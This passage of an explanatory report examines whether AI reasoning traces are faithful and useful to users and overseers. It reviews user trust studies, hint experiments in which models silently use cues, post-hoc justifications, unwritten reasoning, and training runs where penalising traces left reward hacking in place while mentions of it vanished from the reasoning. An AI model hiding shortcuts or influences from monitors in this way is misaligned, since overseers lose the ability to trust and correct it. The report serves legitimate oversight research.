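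Longer text did not increase trust in these experiments. The LSAT participants reported nearly the same trust whether they saw full traces or summaries. In the exam study by Palod and colleagues, one-sided arguments of at most 250 words led to slightly more acceptances than raw traces, which can be several times as long. Shortening a reasoning display may therefore not reduce misplaced trust.

### Noticing errors in the reasoning

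A user could also check the reasoning for mistakes, regardless of whether the answer looks right. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do this. They gave GPT-4V 400 social situations, each with a picture and a short description, and had it write sound reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. They then edited most of these texts to introduce a single flaw, either a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Human annotators confirmed the intended flaw in nearly all cases.

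Each of the 800 participants saw one situation, one piece of reasoning and one verdict. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments. Every situation had a version whose verdict matched the consensus of the dataset's labellers and a version whose verdict did not. The table lists these as right and wrong verdicts, although moral questions have no authoritative answers.

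| Flaw in the reasoning | Reported an error, all verdicts | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Participants overlooked about a third of the contradictions and made-up details, and 61 per cent of the missing steps, even though the first question was whether there was an error. Nobody asks users of an ordinary product this, so they probably miss more.

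A missing step is hard to notice because nothing on the page marks its absence. Six AI models that Park and colleagues tested also had this difficulty, detecting 30 to 68 per cent of missing steps compared with 70 to 94 per cent of contradictions. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the unedited reasoning from such models that the researchers surveyed.

The comment missing from the invoice trace would be even harder to detect. Park and colleagues removed steps that the argument needed, so a careful reader could in principle notice that something was missing, but the invoice agent's argument is complete without the comment.

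People's trust in the system was closely related to whether they agreed with its verdict, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect correlation). This doesn't establish which influences the other, but the researchers also varied the verdict themselves, which is more informative. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 3.02 when the verdict was right but the reasoning contained an invented detail, and 1.97 when the verdict was wrong but the reasoning was sound.

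Some of this is sensible. If a user can tell for herself that the verdict is wrong, she has good reason to distrust the system, however tidy its argument. But a right result can also lead her to trust bad reasoning, as it could with the employee's first invoice.

Participants who overlooked a flaw in the reasoning gave the system 3.12 for trust, close to the 3.23 it received when the reasoning was sound. Those who reported the flaw gave it 1.99.

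Park and colleagues also tested tone by rewording the reasoning to sound hesitant, neutral or confident. Participants reported errors in 50 per cent of the hesitant texts and 41 per cent of the confident ones, but their trust hardly changed. These averages appear to include texts with correct reasoning, so part of the difference may be fewer false alarms in the confident texts.

Some faults in an explanation do make people more cautious. Kim and colleagues first watched people think aloud while using a language model and noticed that inconsistencies and sources affected how much they relied on it. In a follow-up experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent or when the model gave sources. The effect of inconsistency fits the finding that people catch contradictions fairly often. Sources help by giving the reader something to check that the model did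 not write. For an agent, the closest equivalent might be a link to the file it read or to the output of a test.

This suggests that a messy trace can be useful because it is messy. In the exam study, participants said after each problem whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 36 per cent of the answers when they found a full trace unhelpful and 87 per cent when they found it helpful. A calculation from the published figures shows that the answer was wrong in about 56 per cent of the unhelpful cases and 45 per cent of the helpful ones, so confusion was a weak sign of a wrong answer. However, participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

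A summary can remove such signs. Palod and colleagues reproduce a full trace and its summary for a calculus problem. The trace contains every step of the integration, where a student would be most likely to slip. The summary replaces these steps with "After performing the necessary calculations, we find" and the result. The answer was right, but someone reading only the summary could not have spotted an error in the calculation.

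### Why visible steps might persuade people

One explanation is what psychologists call a fluency effect: when a text is easy to follow, readers feel that they understand the subject, whether or not they could now solve the problem themselves. In the exam study, participants rated 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, but only 56.5 per cent of R1's actual traces. The one-sided arguments came from V3, which had not solved the problems.

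This feeling may also make people overconfident, but that is less certain. Fernandes and colleagues tested this with a statistical model in which showing a trace affects how much people enjoy the interaction and how much they trust the AI, and enjoyment and trust then affect how much they overestimate themselves. With both in the model, enjoyment predicted overestimation, but trust did not. They see this as support for the fluency account.

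The effect is small. The full-trace group overestimated its score by 0.70 problems more than the answer-only group, and enjoyment accounts for about 0.14 of that when the model's standardized coefficients are converted to problems. Most of the rest arose because the full-trace group scored lower and didn't notice. Summaries were as enjoyable as full traces but did not reliably increase overestimation. The researchers also didn't measure or vary fluency itself. They asked people once, at the end, how interesting and exciting the interaction was, and people who felt good about their performance may have given higher ratings for that reason.

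Another explanation is that people skip the reasoning because it takes effort to read, and go with the answer. Comments from participants in the LSAT study give this some support. In the full-trace group, 35 per cent described the AI as their main source of answers, and only 21 per cent said they first formed their own view and then compared it with the AI's reasoning. About one in ten complained about the trace. One participant called the responses "so incredibly long", and another asked the model to "dumb it down". In the group shown summaries, 27.5 per cent relied mainly on the AI and 28.6 per cent compared its reasoning with their own.

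Sessions also took longer when people saw reasoning, averaging 43 minutes with the answer alone, 51 with the full trace and 59 with the summary. Part of the difference comes from extra questions that only the two groups shown reasoning answered, but it is odd that sessions were longer with the summary than with the full trace, which had more text. Perhaps people read the summaries and skimmed the traces, but the study did not record what they read, and their workload ratings were nearly identical. In the exam study, people judged answers slightly worse with summaries than with full traces, though the difference could be due to chance. If effort were the main obstacle, summaries should have helped more.

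People may also stop checking once they agree with the result. The table from Park and colleagues seems to confirm this, since participants missed 45 per cent of contradictions when the verdict was right and 18 per cent when it was wrong. But when the reasoning was sound, 27 per cent of participants reported an error that did not exist if the verdict was wrong, compared with 4 per cent if it was right. Closer checking may therefore not be the only reason they missed fewer contradictions when the verdict was wrong.

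Subtracting these false alarms removes most of the contrast. For contradictions, the share of errors people reported exceeded the false alarm rate by 51 points when the verdict was right and 55 points when it was wrong. The figures were 47 and 51 points for invented details, and 27 and 21 for missing steps. People who saw a wrong verdict were more willing to report a problem, but they were hardly better at telling flawed reasoning from sound. Park and colleagues note that their data do not show that agreement reduces attention.

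In a product, a reminder to read the steps might help if agreement makes people careless. But if disagreement makes people suspicious of everything, including good reasoning, the reminder could lead to more complaints without making the complaints more accurate. Asking users to say exactly where the error is would help distinguish the two, because people who are merely suspicious would often point to the wrong place.

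### From single answers to agent runs

All of these participants judged one answer at a time and had little other information besides the text in front of them. An agent run contains many more steps, so its reasoning takes much longer to read. An employee who skims a page of reasoning about a logic puzzle will hardly read the reasoning behind an afternoon of code changes.

Agent users can also have evidence that the exam participants lacked, such as the action log and the changed files. Traces could be more useful when users can compare them with this evidence. None of these experiments included such records, so they don't show whether a log, a trace or both would help an employee most. Participants also made their judgments only after the AI had finished or had at least written out its reasoning. An agent's user might notice a bad plan early and stop the agent before it edits anything, but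 a measure of accepted answers would not capture that benefit.

Participants also had little chance to learn from experience. They saw at most ten problems and weren't told while answering which answers had been wrong. Someone who works with the same agent for months will discover some of its mistakes, perhaps when an invoice doesn't match the ledger. She may learn which kinds of reasoning to distrust, or she may stop reading the reasoning because the agent is usually right.

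Agents are also usually right more than half the time, and this changes which display looks best. Suppose the invoice agent produces 100 fixes, 90 of them right, and the employee accepts right and wrong fixes at the rates calculated from the exam study. She would reject 35 good fixes with the answer alone, 29 with arguments for and against, and 22 with the full trace. She would accept 5 bad fixes with either of the first two displays and 5 or 6 with the full trace.

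The rates would not carry over exactly, since people accept more from a system they know to be reliable, and the margins of error are wide. In the exam study, users judged answers equally accurately with traces and with two-sided arguments. Here, switching from the trace to the two-sided arguments would lead the employee to reject about seven more good fixes while avoiding slightly less than one bad fix. The switch would make sense only if accepting a bad fix did roughly nine times as much damage as rejecting a good one, which is plausible for a tax calculation but less so for the wording of a button.

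## What written reasoning can leave out

A reasoning trace may not contain the main reason for the answer, so a reader can check every sentence and still miss it. The invoice agent's trace, for example, leaves out the comment about rounding. In an ordinary run, nobody can look up the real reason, so researchers have set up situations in which they know what influenced the model, or can tell that its stated reasons don't hold up.

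### How a model produces its reasoning text

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, which turn the text into long lists of numbers and transform them repeatedly. The last layer gives every possible next token a probability. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The reader sees only the resulting text, not the vast amount of arithmetic used to produce each token.

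Later passes can use the internal numbers from earlier passes as well as the words. Information can therefore affect an answer many sentences later without appearing in any of those sentences. Once the invoice agent has read the comment about rounding, the comment can influence every later token, even if the agent never mentions it.

Writing out intermediate steps helps a model compute an answer. Suppose a model has to multiply 47 by 86. If it first writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and that 47 × 6 is 282, it only has to add those two numbers to get 4,042. Because the model uses what it wrote to reach the answer, a mistake in either number would probably carry through to the result.

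The text can also be a partial report. The invoice agent may have weighed both the comment and the accounting convention but written down only the convention. Or the comment may have settled the choice as soon as the agent read it, and the agent then wrote the sentences about accounting as a justification. The trace could be worded identically in both cases. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from a Canadian AI institute, describes traces as reasonable accounts of how one might think through a problem, like something a tutor might say. Such an account can be a good guide to the problem without describing how the model solved it.

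### Anthropic's hint experiment

In April 2025, Anthropic published an experiment that much of the later work copies. The researchers gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the options. Some hints were correct and others deliberately wrong. If a model chose D without the hint but C with a hint pointing to C, the researchers inferred that it had used the hint. They then checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. Some answers change between runs anyway, so the researchers corrected the published rates for chance.

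The hints took six forms:

- a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option
- an earlier turn in the conversation where the model appears to have given that answer already
- a series of solved examples with a mark beside the right option, followed by a question with the same mark
- data attached to the question that include an answer
- code from a program that grades the answers
- a message that the model has gained unauthorized access to the system, followed by the answer

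When a model had used the hint, Claude's traces mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and R1's 39 per cent. For the more troubling group of hints, which includes unauthorized access, Claude's traces mentioned the hint more often than average (41 per cent) and R1's less often (19 per cent).

Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity can't explain the omissions. Users also can't assume that a long trace is complete. Traces mentioned the hint less often on harder questions.

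The questions may have been so easy that the models hardly needed to reason in writing. To test this, the researchers trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems so that it would rely more on its written reasoning. Mentions at first rose by a relative 63 per cent on one set of questions and 41 per cent on another, then levelled off at rates of 28 and 20 per cent.

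In a further test, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. It learned to do this more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the test settings it mentioned the hint in less than 2 per cent of its traces. Often it wrote an argument for the wrong option instead. Anthropic gives the example of a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer, where the hint wrongly points to fish and the model justifies that answer at length in its trace.

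The 25 per cent figure covers only cases in which a planted hint had changed the answer, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of ordinary traces are unfaithful. Nobody knows how many everyday answers have a hidden cause of this kind. Anthropic also describes the scenarios as somewhat contrived and notes that a model may be unable to leave out its real reasoning when a task is hard enough. But the experiment shows that a model can use a piece of information to reach an answer, then write a long and relevant argument for that answer without mentioning the information.

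### Newer models and the problem of counting mentions

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, using the same six kinds of hint and 498 questions. Across the 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint varied widely, with ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash at 39.7 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale at 89.9 per cent. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. A product team therefore can't assume that one model's rate applies to another, or that a larger model will have more complete traces.

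The type of hint mattered too. Models acknowledged the influence of their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5 per cent of cases, and that of the professor's opinion in 53.9 per cent. Young also describes Cornish and Rogers's test of DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If agents behave like this, the first firm's invoice is a typical case where the reasoning would leave out the comment's influence, because the comment led to the right edit. The employee would also have no wrong result to make her suspicious.

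These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a mention. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched traces and final answers separately for words related to each hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". The table shows where the words appeared in 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint.

| | Final answer contains a hint word | Final answer contains none |
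|---|---|---|
| **Trace contains a hint word** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Trace contains none** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

On this count, a user who read only the final answer would find no reference to the hint in more than half of the cases. Reading the trace as well would reduce that share to 11.8 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case, with hint words in 93 per cent of its traces and in none of its 819 final answers. These results support showing traces, a point that the 25 per cent figure from Anthropic's experiment obscures on its own.

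But the word search probably overstates how often the traces acknowledge the hints. Its search terms include "consistent", "source" and "pattern", which also appear in ordinary scientific reasoning. For the hint about an earlier answer, the search found a matching word in about 83 per cent of cases, while a language model judging nearly the same material found an acknowledgment in 35.5 per cent. For the professor's opinion, the figures were 97.6 and 53.9 per cent. A trace can repeat the remark about the professor while going over the question and then give unrelated reasons for agreeing with him. A user would have to work out that his opinion had determined the answer.

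### Influences that arrive through tools

In all these tests, the hint was part of the prompt, but agents get much of their information through tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference affects what the trace contains.

The researchers gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, along with evidence of what the user would prefer to hear. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the evidence suggests that the user is liberal or conservative. The researchers put this evidence either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, with identical wording. The evidence was either a short summary that stated the preference outright or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had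 to infer it.

Gema and colleagues looked at answers that agreed with the user and counted how many of the traces recorded a decision to adapt the answer to the user's preference, a stricter test than whether a trace mentions the preference. In all 15 models, traces recorded this decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. Traces were also less likely to record the decision when the model had to infer the preference.

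The size of the gap needs careful interpretation because it is based only on answers that took the preferred side. OLMo rarely took that side when the preference came from a tool, so it had few unrecorded decisions in total. Among all answers to questions with a planted preference, the share that followed it without saying so was higher with tools in every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

The measure also doesn't prove that the preference caused each matching answer. Gema and colleagues counted only questions on which the same model took no firm position without the evidence, but some answers must still have matched the user's preference by coincidence. In those cases, a trace that doesn't mention the preference has left nothing out. If coincidental matches were more common with tool results, they would account for part of the gap.

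The invoice agent finds the rounding comment by opening a file, so the comment reaches it through a tool. If the employee had written "please round each line first" in her request, the trace would be more likely to show that the agent was following an instruction. She would also need the trace less, because she would know what she had asked for. In this study, traces least often record the influences that a user is least likely to know about. The comparison is not exact, because the rounding comment is a technical recommendation and the study dealt with preferences and opinions.

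As a possible remedy, Gema and colleagues instructed models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap between tools and user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the traces became worse at recording preferences from the user's message. The instruction helped with GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek V4 models, whose traces left out fewer influences from tools. A developer could try such an instruction but would have to check its effect on her own model.

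More reasoning doesn't reliably fix these omissions either. At higher effort settings, OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models omitted fewer decisions from their written reasoning, but DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change.

The researchers had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and rate how far each answer had adapted to a preference. They scored these ratings on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With everything available, including the trace, the model scored between 0.71 and 0.73. The trace added only 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference came from the user, and no detectable amount when it came from a tool. Almost all of the useful evidence was already in the tool result and the answer. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, gained 0.02 to 0.03 from the trace in every condition. For an influence like the rounding comment, this suggests that a link to the relevant passage in the file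 the agent read may be more useful to a user than the agent's reasoning about it.

### Arguments for an answer already settled

Hint experiments can show that a trace omits something, but not whether the model had settled on its answer before writing the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026; first released in March 2025) looked for this without planting hints. The researchers asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no.

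In one example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 99 per cent of runs, and in the trace they print, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When they swapped the two names, the right answer became yes, but the model still answered no in 63 per cent of runs. In the trace printed for that question, it reasoned that one place can't meaningfully be south of another on a different continent. Someone who had asked only one of the questions might have accepted the reasoning given for it.

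Other models changed the facts instead of the argument. For example, they gave different release dates for the same film, so that they reached the same answer both times.

The researchers used 4,834 pairs of questions and collected ten responses to each question. To avoid counting random slips, they flagged a pair only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no across the whole group of similar questions, and do worse on the question where that answer was wrong.

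| Model | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The models that write long reasoning before they answer did much better than the older ones, but progress wasn't steady. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had four times the rate of its predecessor. Raising its thinking limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens increased the rate slightly, because the model invented grounds for a yes or no on some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

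Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints only a quarter of the time in Anthropic's experiment, yet with extended thinking it had just two flagged pairs in the paired-question test. These results are compatible because Anthropic counted only cases in which a hint had swayed the model, while most of the paired questions contain nothing that would sway it. A model that knows both facts will usually answer both questions correctly, and then the test can't detect any fault in its traces. A low rate of flagged pairs suggests that the model's answers are consistent, but it doesn't show how much the traces omit.

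It is also hard to prove that the conclusion came first. Changing the order of the names might lead a model to recall different facts, and those facts might then lead it to a different answer, in which case the reasoning did produce the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is less likely, partly because of evidence they call preliminary: they could detect some of the lean towards yes or no in the model's internal numbers before the reasoning began. Young cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues that is consistent with this evidence. It used similar measurements and found that models often commit to an answer early in the trace and then keep writing.

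Arcuschin and colleagues found a related fault in traces for mathematics problems. In some cases, a model used an illogical step to reach a correct result, then presented the result as proved. When they showed the same model the step separately, it classified the step as illogical.

The invoice agent could easily produce this kind of text, because both ways of rounding are real accounting practices. If the comment had recommended adding the lines first, the agent could have cited a convention for that too.

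### Problems solved without writing

A trace can also be incomplete simply because the model did part of the work without writing anything. The more a model can do without writing, the less a reader can learn from its text. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

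One of its tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. Difficulty is expressed as the estimated time a strong competition student would need, not the model's own running time. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests solved problems that would take about 6 minutes.

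The test measures what a model can do without writing, not how much Astra leaves unwritten in normal use, when its writing is unrestricted. Still, a bookkeeper would need less than six minutes to choose a rounding rule. Mathematics problems and coding decisions are not directly comparable, but even the earlier models could probably have made that choice without writing out their reasoning. An agent run consists largely of small decisions like this one.

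In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) connect this ability to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They found that models with lower perplexity, meaning those that predict text better, can also reason better without writing. A plausible explanation is that books and web pages often give a result without the working, so the model has to do some of the working internally to predict the result. In the LessWrong forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation and urges every leading laboratory to publish its figures, as OpenAI has done.

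If this is right, the problem will grow without anyone intending it, because the purpose of pretraining is better prediction and developers are unlikely to give that up to keep traces readable. Wang and colleagues call their measurements imperfect proxies, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning text.

A model's architecture also affects how much reasoning it can do without writing. In an ordinary model, each token passes through the stack of layers once. A looped model sends it through the same layers several times before writing anything, which is called recurrent depth. A model that runs 40 layers four times does 160 layers' worth of computation between one token and the next. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped model (draganover). Wang and colleagues also found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning. Neither source establishes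 how much of Astra's result comes from looping and how much from better pretraining.

In a news report from early September 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) wrote that safety researchers believed Astra was reasoning less in visible text. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, a news report from the same period, wrote that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. Users therefore can't assume that an agent had little to work out just because its trace is short or part of a run has no reasoning text.

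An agent still has to write out its tool calls. As models do more of their reasoning internally, the trace may get shorter, but the invoice agent's log would still have six entries.

### The dispute over whether traces explain answers

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from results like these. Fazl Barez and colleagues argue that reasoning traces are not explanations, as does the group around Subbarao Kambhampati, who co-wrote the exam study on false trust. In their view, a trace's resemblance to human thinking is no evidence that it describes what the model did. The hint experiments support this view, and so do the paired questions, where one model defended the same answer with two incompatible arguments.

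In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the research organisation METR accepts that traces don't accurately represent every step behind an answer, but considers complete accuracy a higher standard than most safety work requires. METR suggests thinking of the trace as a scratchpad that the model uses when it has to remember intermediate results or plan ahead. A reader can learn a lot from a scratchpad even if it was never meant as an explanation.

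Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, similarly describe reading traces as an imperfect method that will miss some misbehaviour but is promising enough to develop alongside other safety methods. They warn that the method may be fragile and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI's chief scientist was a co-author, as Constantin points out, and the company's later findings on pretraining support a warning he helped to write.

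Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint experiments. They argue that a model has to compress a huge computation into a few sentences, so a trace that leaves out the hint may be incomplete but still accurate in what it includes. They applied two other tests to traces that the hint method had marked as unfaithful. One replaces the reasoning with meaningless filler to see whether the answer depends on it, and the other makes the model unlearn individual steps. In some models, more than half of the marked traces counted as faithful under tests of this kind.

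They also found that models mentioned hints far more often when allowed to generate more text, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings. They conclude that tight length limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness. Length limits can't be the whole explanation, because in Anthropic's experiment the traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

Whether a trace is incomplete or false matters less to someone repairing an agent. The invoice agent may have considered the accounting convention, with the comment only settling a close decision. The trace would then be accurate but incomplete, and it would still lead a developer away from the comment.

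Much of the disagreement depends on whether the model needed to write out its reasoning to get its answer. If it did, later steps depend on results in the text, and a reader who finds an error there has probably found something that affected the outcome. The optimistic view fits long calculations, plans with many dependent steps and searches for a bug across many files. It also fits monitoring for misconduct that takes some planning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than looking at its actions and outputs alone. Gema and colleagues found almost no such benefit, but their models only had to lean towards one side of an argument, which takes no planning.

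The sceptical view fits answers that the model could give straight away, such as matters of opinion, familiar facts and choices between options that are all easy to defend. In these cases, the written reasoning could contain almost anything without changing the answer. This category is growing if models can now solve problems that would take a gifted student 40 minutes without writing out any steps.

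A single agent run can contain both kinds of text. The invoice agent may need to note which function calculates the tax and which file calls it, because it will use those notes to make the edit. A developer can follow these notes with some confidence and check them against the code. But the agent could have made the same edit without writing down why it rounds each line first, so the developer should treat that explanation as a suggestion about where to look.

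## How training and summarising change the displayed text

The invoice agent left the comment out of its trace without anyone asking it to. What the employee reads also depends on training, which shapes how a model writes its reasoning, and on whether a second model condenses that reasoning before she sees it.

### Penalties on reasoning text

After pretraining, developers improve a model through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a grader, which may be a program or another model, scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to produce text like its high-scoring attempts.

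A model asked to make some tests pass can write a correct program, or one that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected results. The second approach is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the developers wanted. If the model writes in its trace that it will return the expected values, a grader that reads the trace can deduct points.

The model can avoid the deduction by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it. If it stops cheating, it loses points on every task it can't solve honestly, but it loses no points by leaving out the sentence that mentions the cheating. Training can therefore favour leaving that sentence out, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

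*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. When the model was rewarded only for passing tests it had been given, its scores on those tests kept rising while its scores on a held-back set fell sharply. Its traces openly described the cheating. The researchers then added a second language model that read the traces and penalised any cheating it found. This second model found some cheating at first and later found none, but the gap between the two sets of scores persisted, so the first model was still cheating.

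### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026, Google disclosed that it had accidentally done something similar. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in a LessWrong post, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

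| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up by a relative 26% |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down by a relative 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Shortcuts had probably become more common, although anyone judging by the vocabulary of the traces would have thought they had become much rarer.

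If the first row reflects the number of hacks, there were roughly 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. The telltale words declined much more, so the remaining mentions were probably shorter or vaguer. Nearly two thirds of the hacks were still mentioned in the traces at the end, so the traces were still of some use.

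In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in these mentions, although it compares only two runs. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, since a model may discover more shortcuts as training continues even without the penalty. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

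### Weaker and less direct pressure

Other companies have made the same kind of mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic exposed the traces of Claude Mythos Preview to its graders in about 8 per cent of training episodes. This was at least the second such incident at the company.

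Graders had access to the traces during some of the training of several recent OpenAI models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses the consequences. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, these graders scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts. OpenAI found no measurable damage. Access to the trace had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a standard measure of how much a monitor can learn from the traces stayed fairly constant.

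The reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI but describes a change that its tests could miss. Suppose a model mentions a dangerous goal in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader gives a lower score only in those cases. Over a very long training run, the model could learn to leave out such remarks without changing anything else in its traces, and an average over many tasks would hardly change. OpenAI also ran experiments that affected more attempts than the training of the released models did, but these measured other properties, such as how confident the traces sounded.

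Google penalised the content that disappeared from the traces, while OpenAI's graders could read the traces but apparently made little use of them. This may explain the different results, and it suggests that a grader can have some access to traces without ruining them.

Keeping traces away from graders doesn't fully protect the traces from the effects of training. The reviewer notes that training on outputs can also change how a model reasons in writing, and that OpenAI sometimes trains models on text from earlier models, which may pass on the earlier models' habits. Korbak and colleagues warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a penalty on length might lead a model to skip important steps. A company that shortens its traces to save money could therefore make them less informative without meaning to hide anything.

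A badly chosen reward can have a similar effect. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compares ordinary models with models that learned from faulty rewards. The ordinary models cheated 5 per cent of the time on average, while the others cheated at least 59 per cent of the time on coding tasks and at least 93 per cent on two other kinds of task. In their traces, the models trained on faulty rewards either appeared to comply with the instructions or wrote only short, uninformative phrases, and then cheated in the output. Replacing the monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, with the newer GPT-5.6 Luna helped only a little.

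Monitoring worked better on coding tasks when the trace was long and contained a draft of the program. The monitor could then find the cheating in the draft, even when the trace contained no admission. A developer reading a coding agent's trace may likewise learn more from draft code than from the sentences around it.

Models can also change their traces on request. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, none of 13 models followed instructions about its reasoning text more than 15.4 per cent of the time. But the UK's AI Security Institute has since reported that recent models have better control over what this text shows.

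### The argument for hiding raw traces

These results are the basis of an argument for keeping raw traces from users. OpenAI made an early version of this argument in September 2024, when it released o1, its first reasoning model, without showing the traces. It wanted to monitor the model through its traces, and argued that this would work only if it did not train them to follow its content rules or to please users. Such traces might contain material that OpenAI did not want users to see, so it showed a summary instead. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, including what rivals could learn from the traces.

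The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises against training traces to "look nice". It also declines to recommend publishing them, because developers could then face outside pressure to "sanitize" or "curate" them.

For users to cause this harm, four things have to happen:

1. Users see the raw trace.
2. Some of them dislike it and give it a bad rating or complain.
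3. The company lets these reactions influence training.
4. The model learns to write more pleasing traces without working any differently.

The Google and OpenAI experiments support the fourth step. They penalised signs of cheating and did not use customer complaints, but training would work the same way if users gave low ratings to visible doubt or a clumsy first attempt.

Some evidence supports the second step too. Participants in the LSAT study complained about long traces, as did the experienced users whom Chen and colleagues surveyed. But when detailed reasoning disappeared from Google's AI Studio, developers objected in a forum thread, *Massive Regression*, that reached 105 comments, though one thread can't show what most users want.

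The third step is up to the company. The known accidents happened because the companies' own training software gave graders access to the traces, without any involvement from users. Withholding raw traces from users does not stop a grader inside the company from reading them.

### Keeping users' reactions out of training

A company could show raw traces and still break the chain at the third step. Removing any rating button from the reasoning panel isn't enough, because a user who reads a rambling trace may give a good answer a low rating. If the company trains on ratings of answers, that low rating discourages everything the model wrote in that attempt, including the trace.

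The company would therefore have to collect ratings for training only from sessions that hid the trace, or do without users' ratings. It would also need software that removes the trace before a grader scores an attempt, and regular checks that this works. These checks are feasible, since OpenAI used an automatic system to find cases where its own graders had accidentally received the trace.

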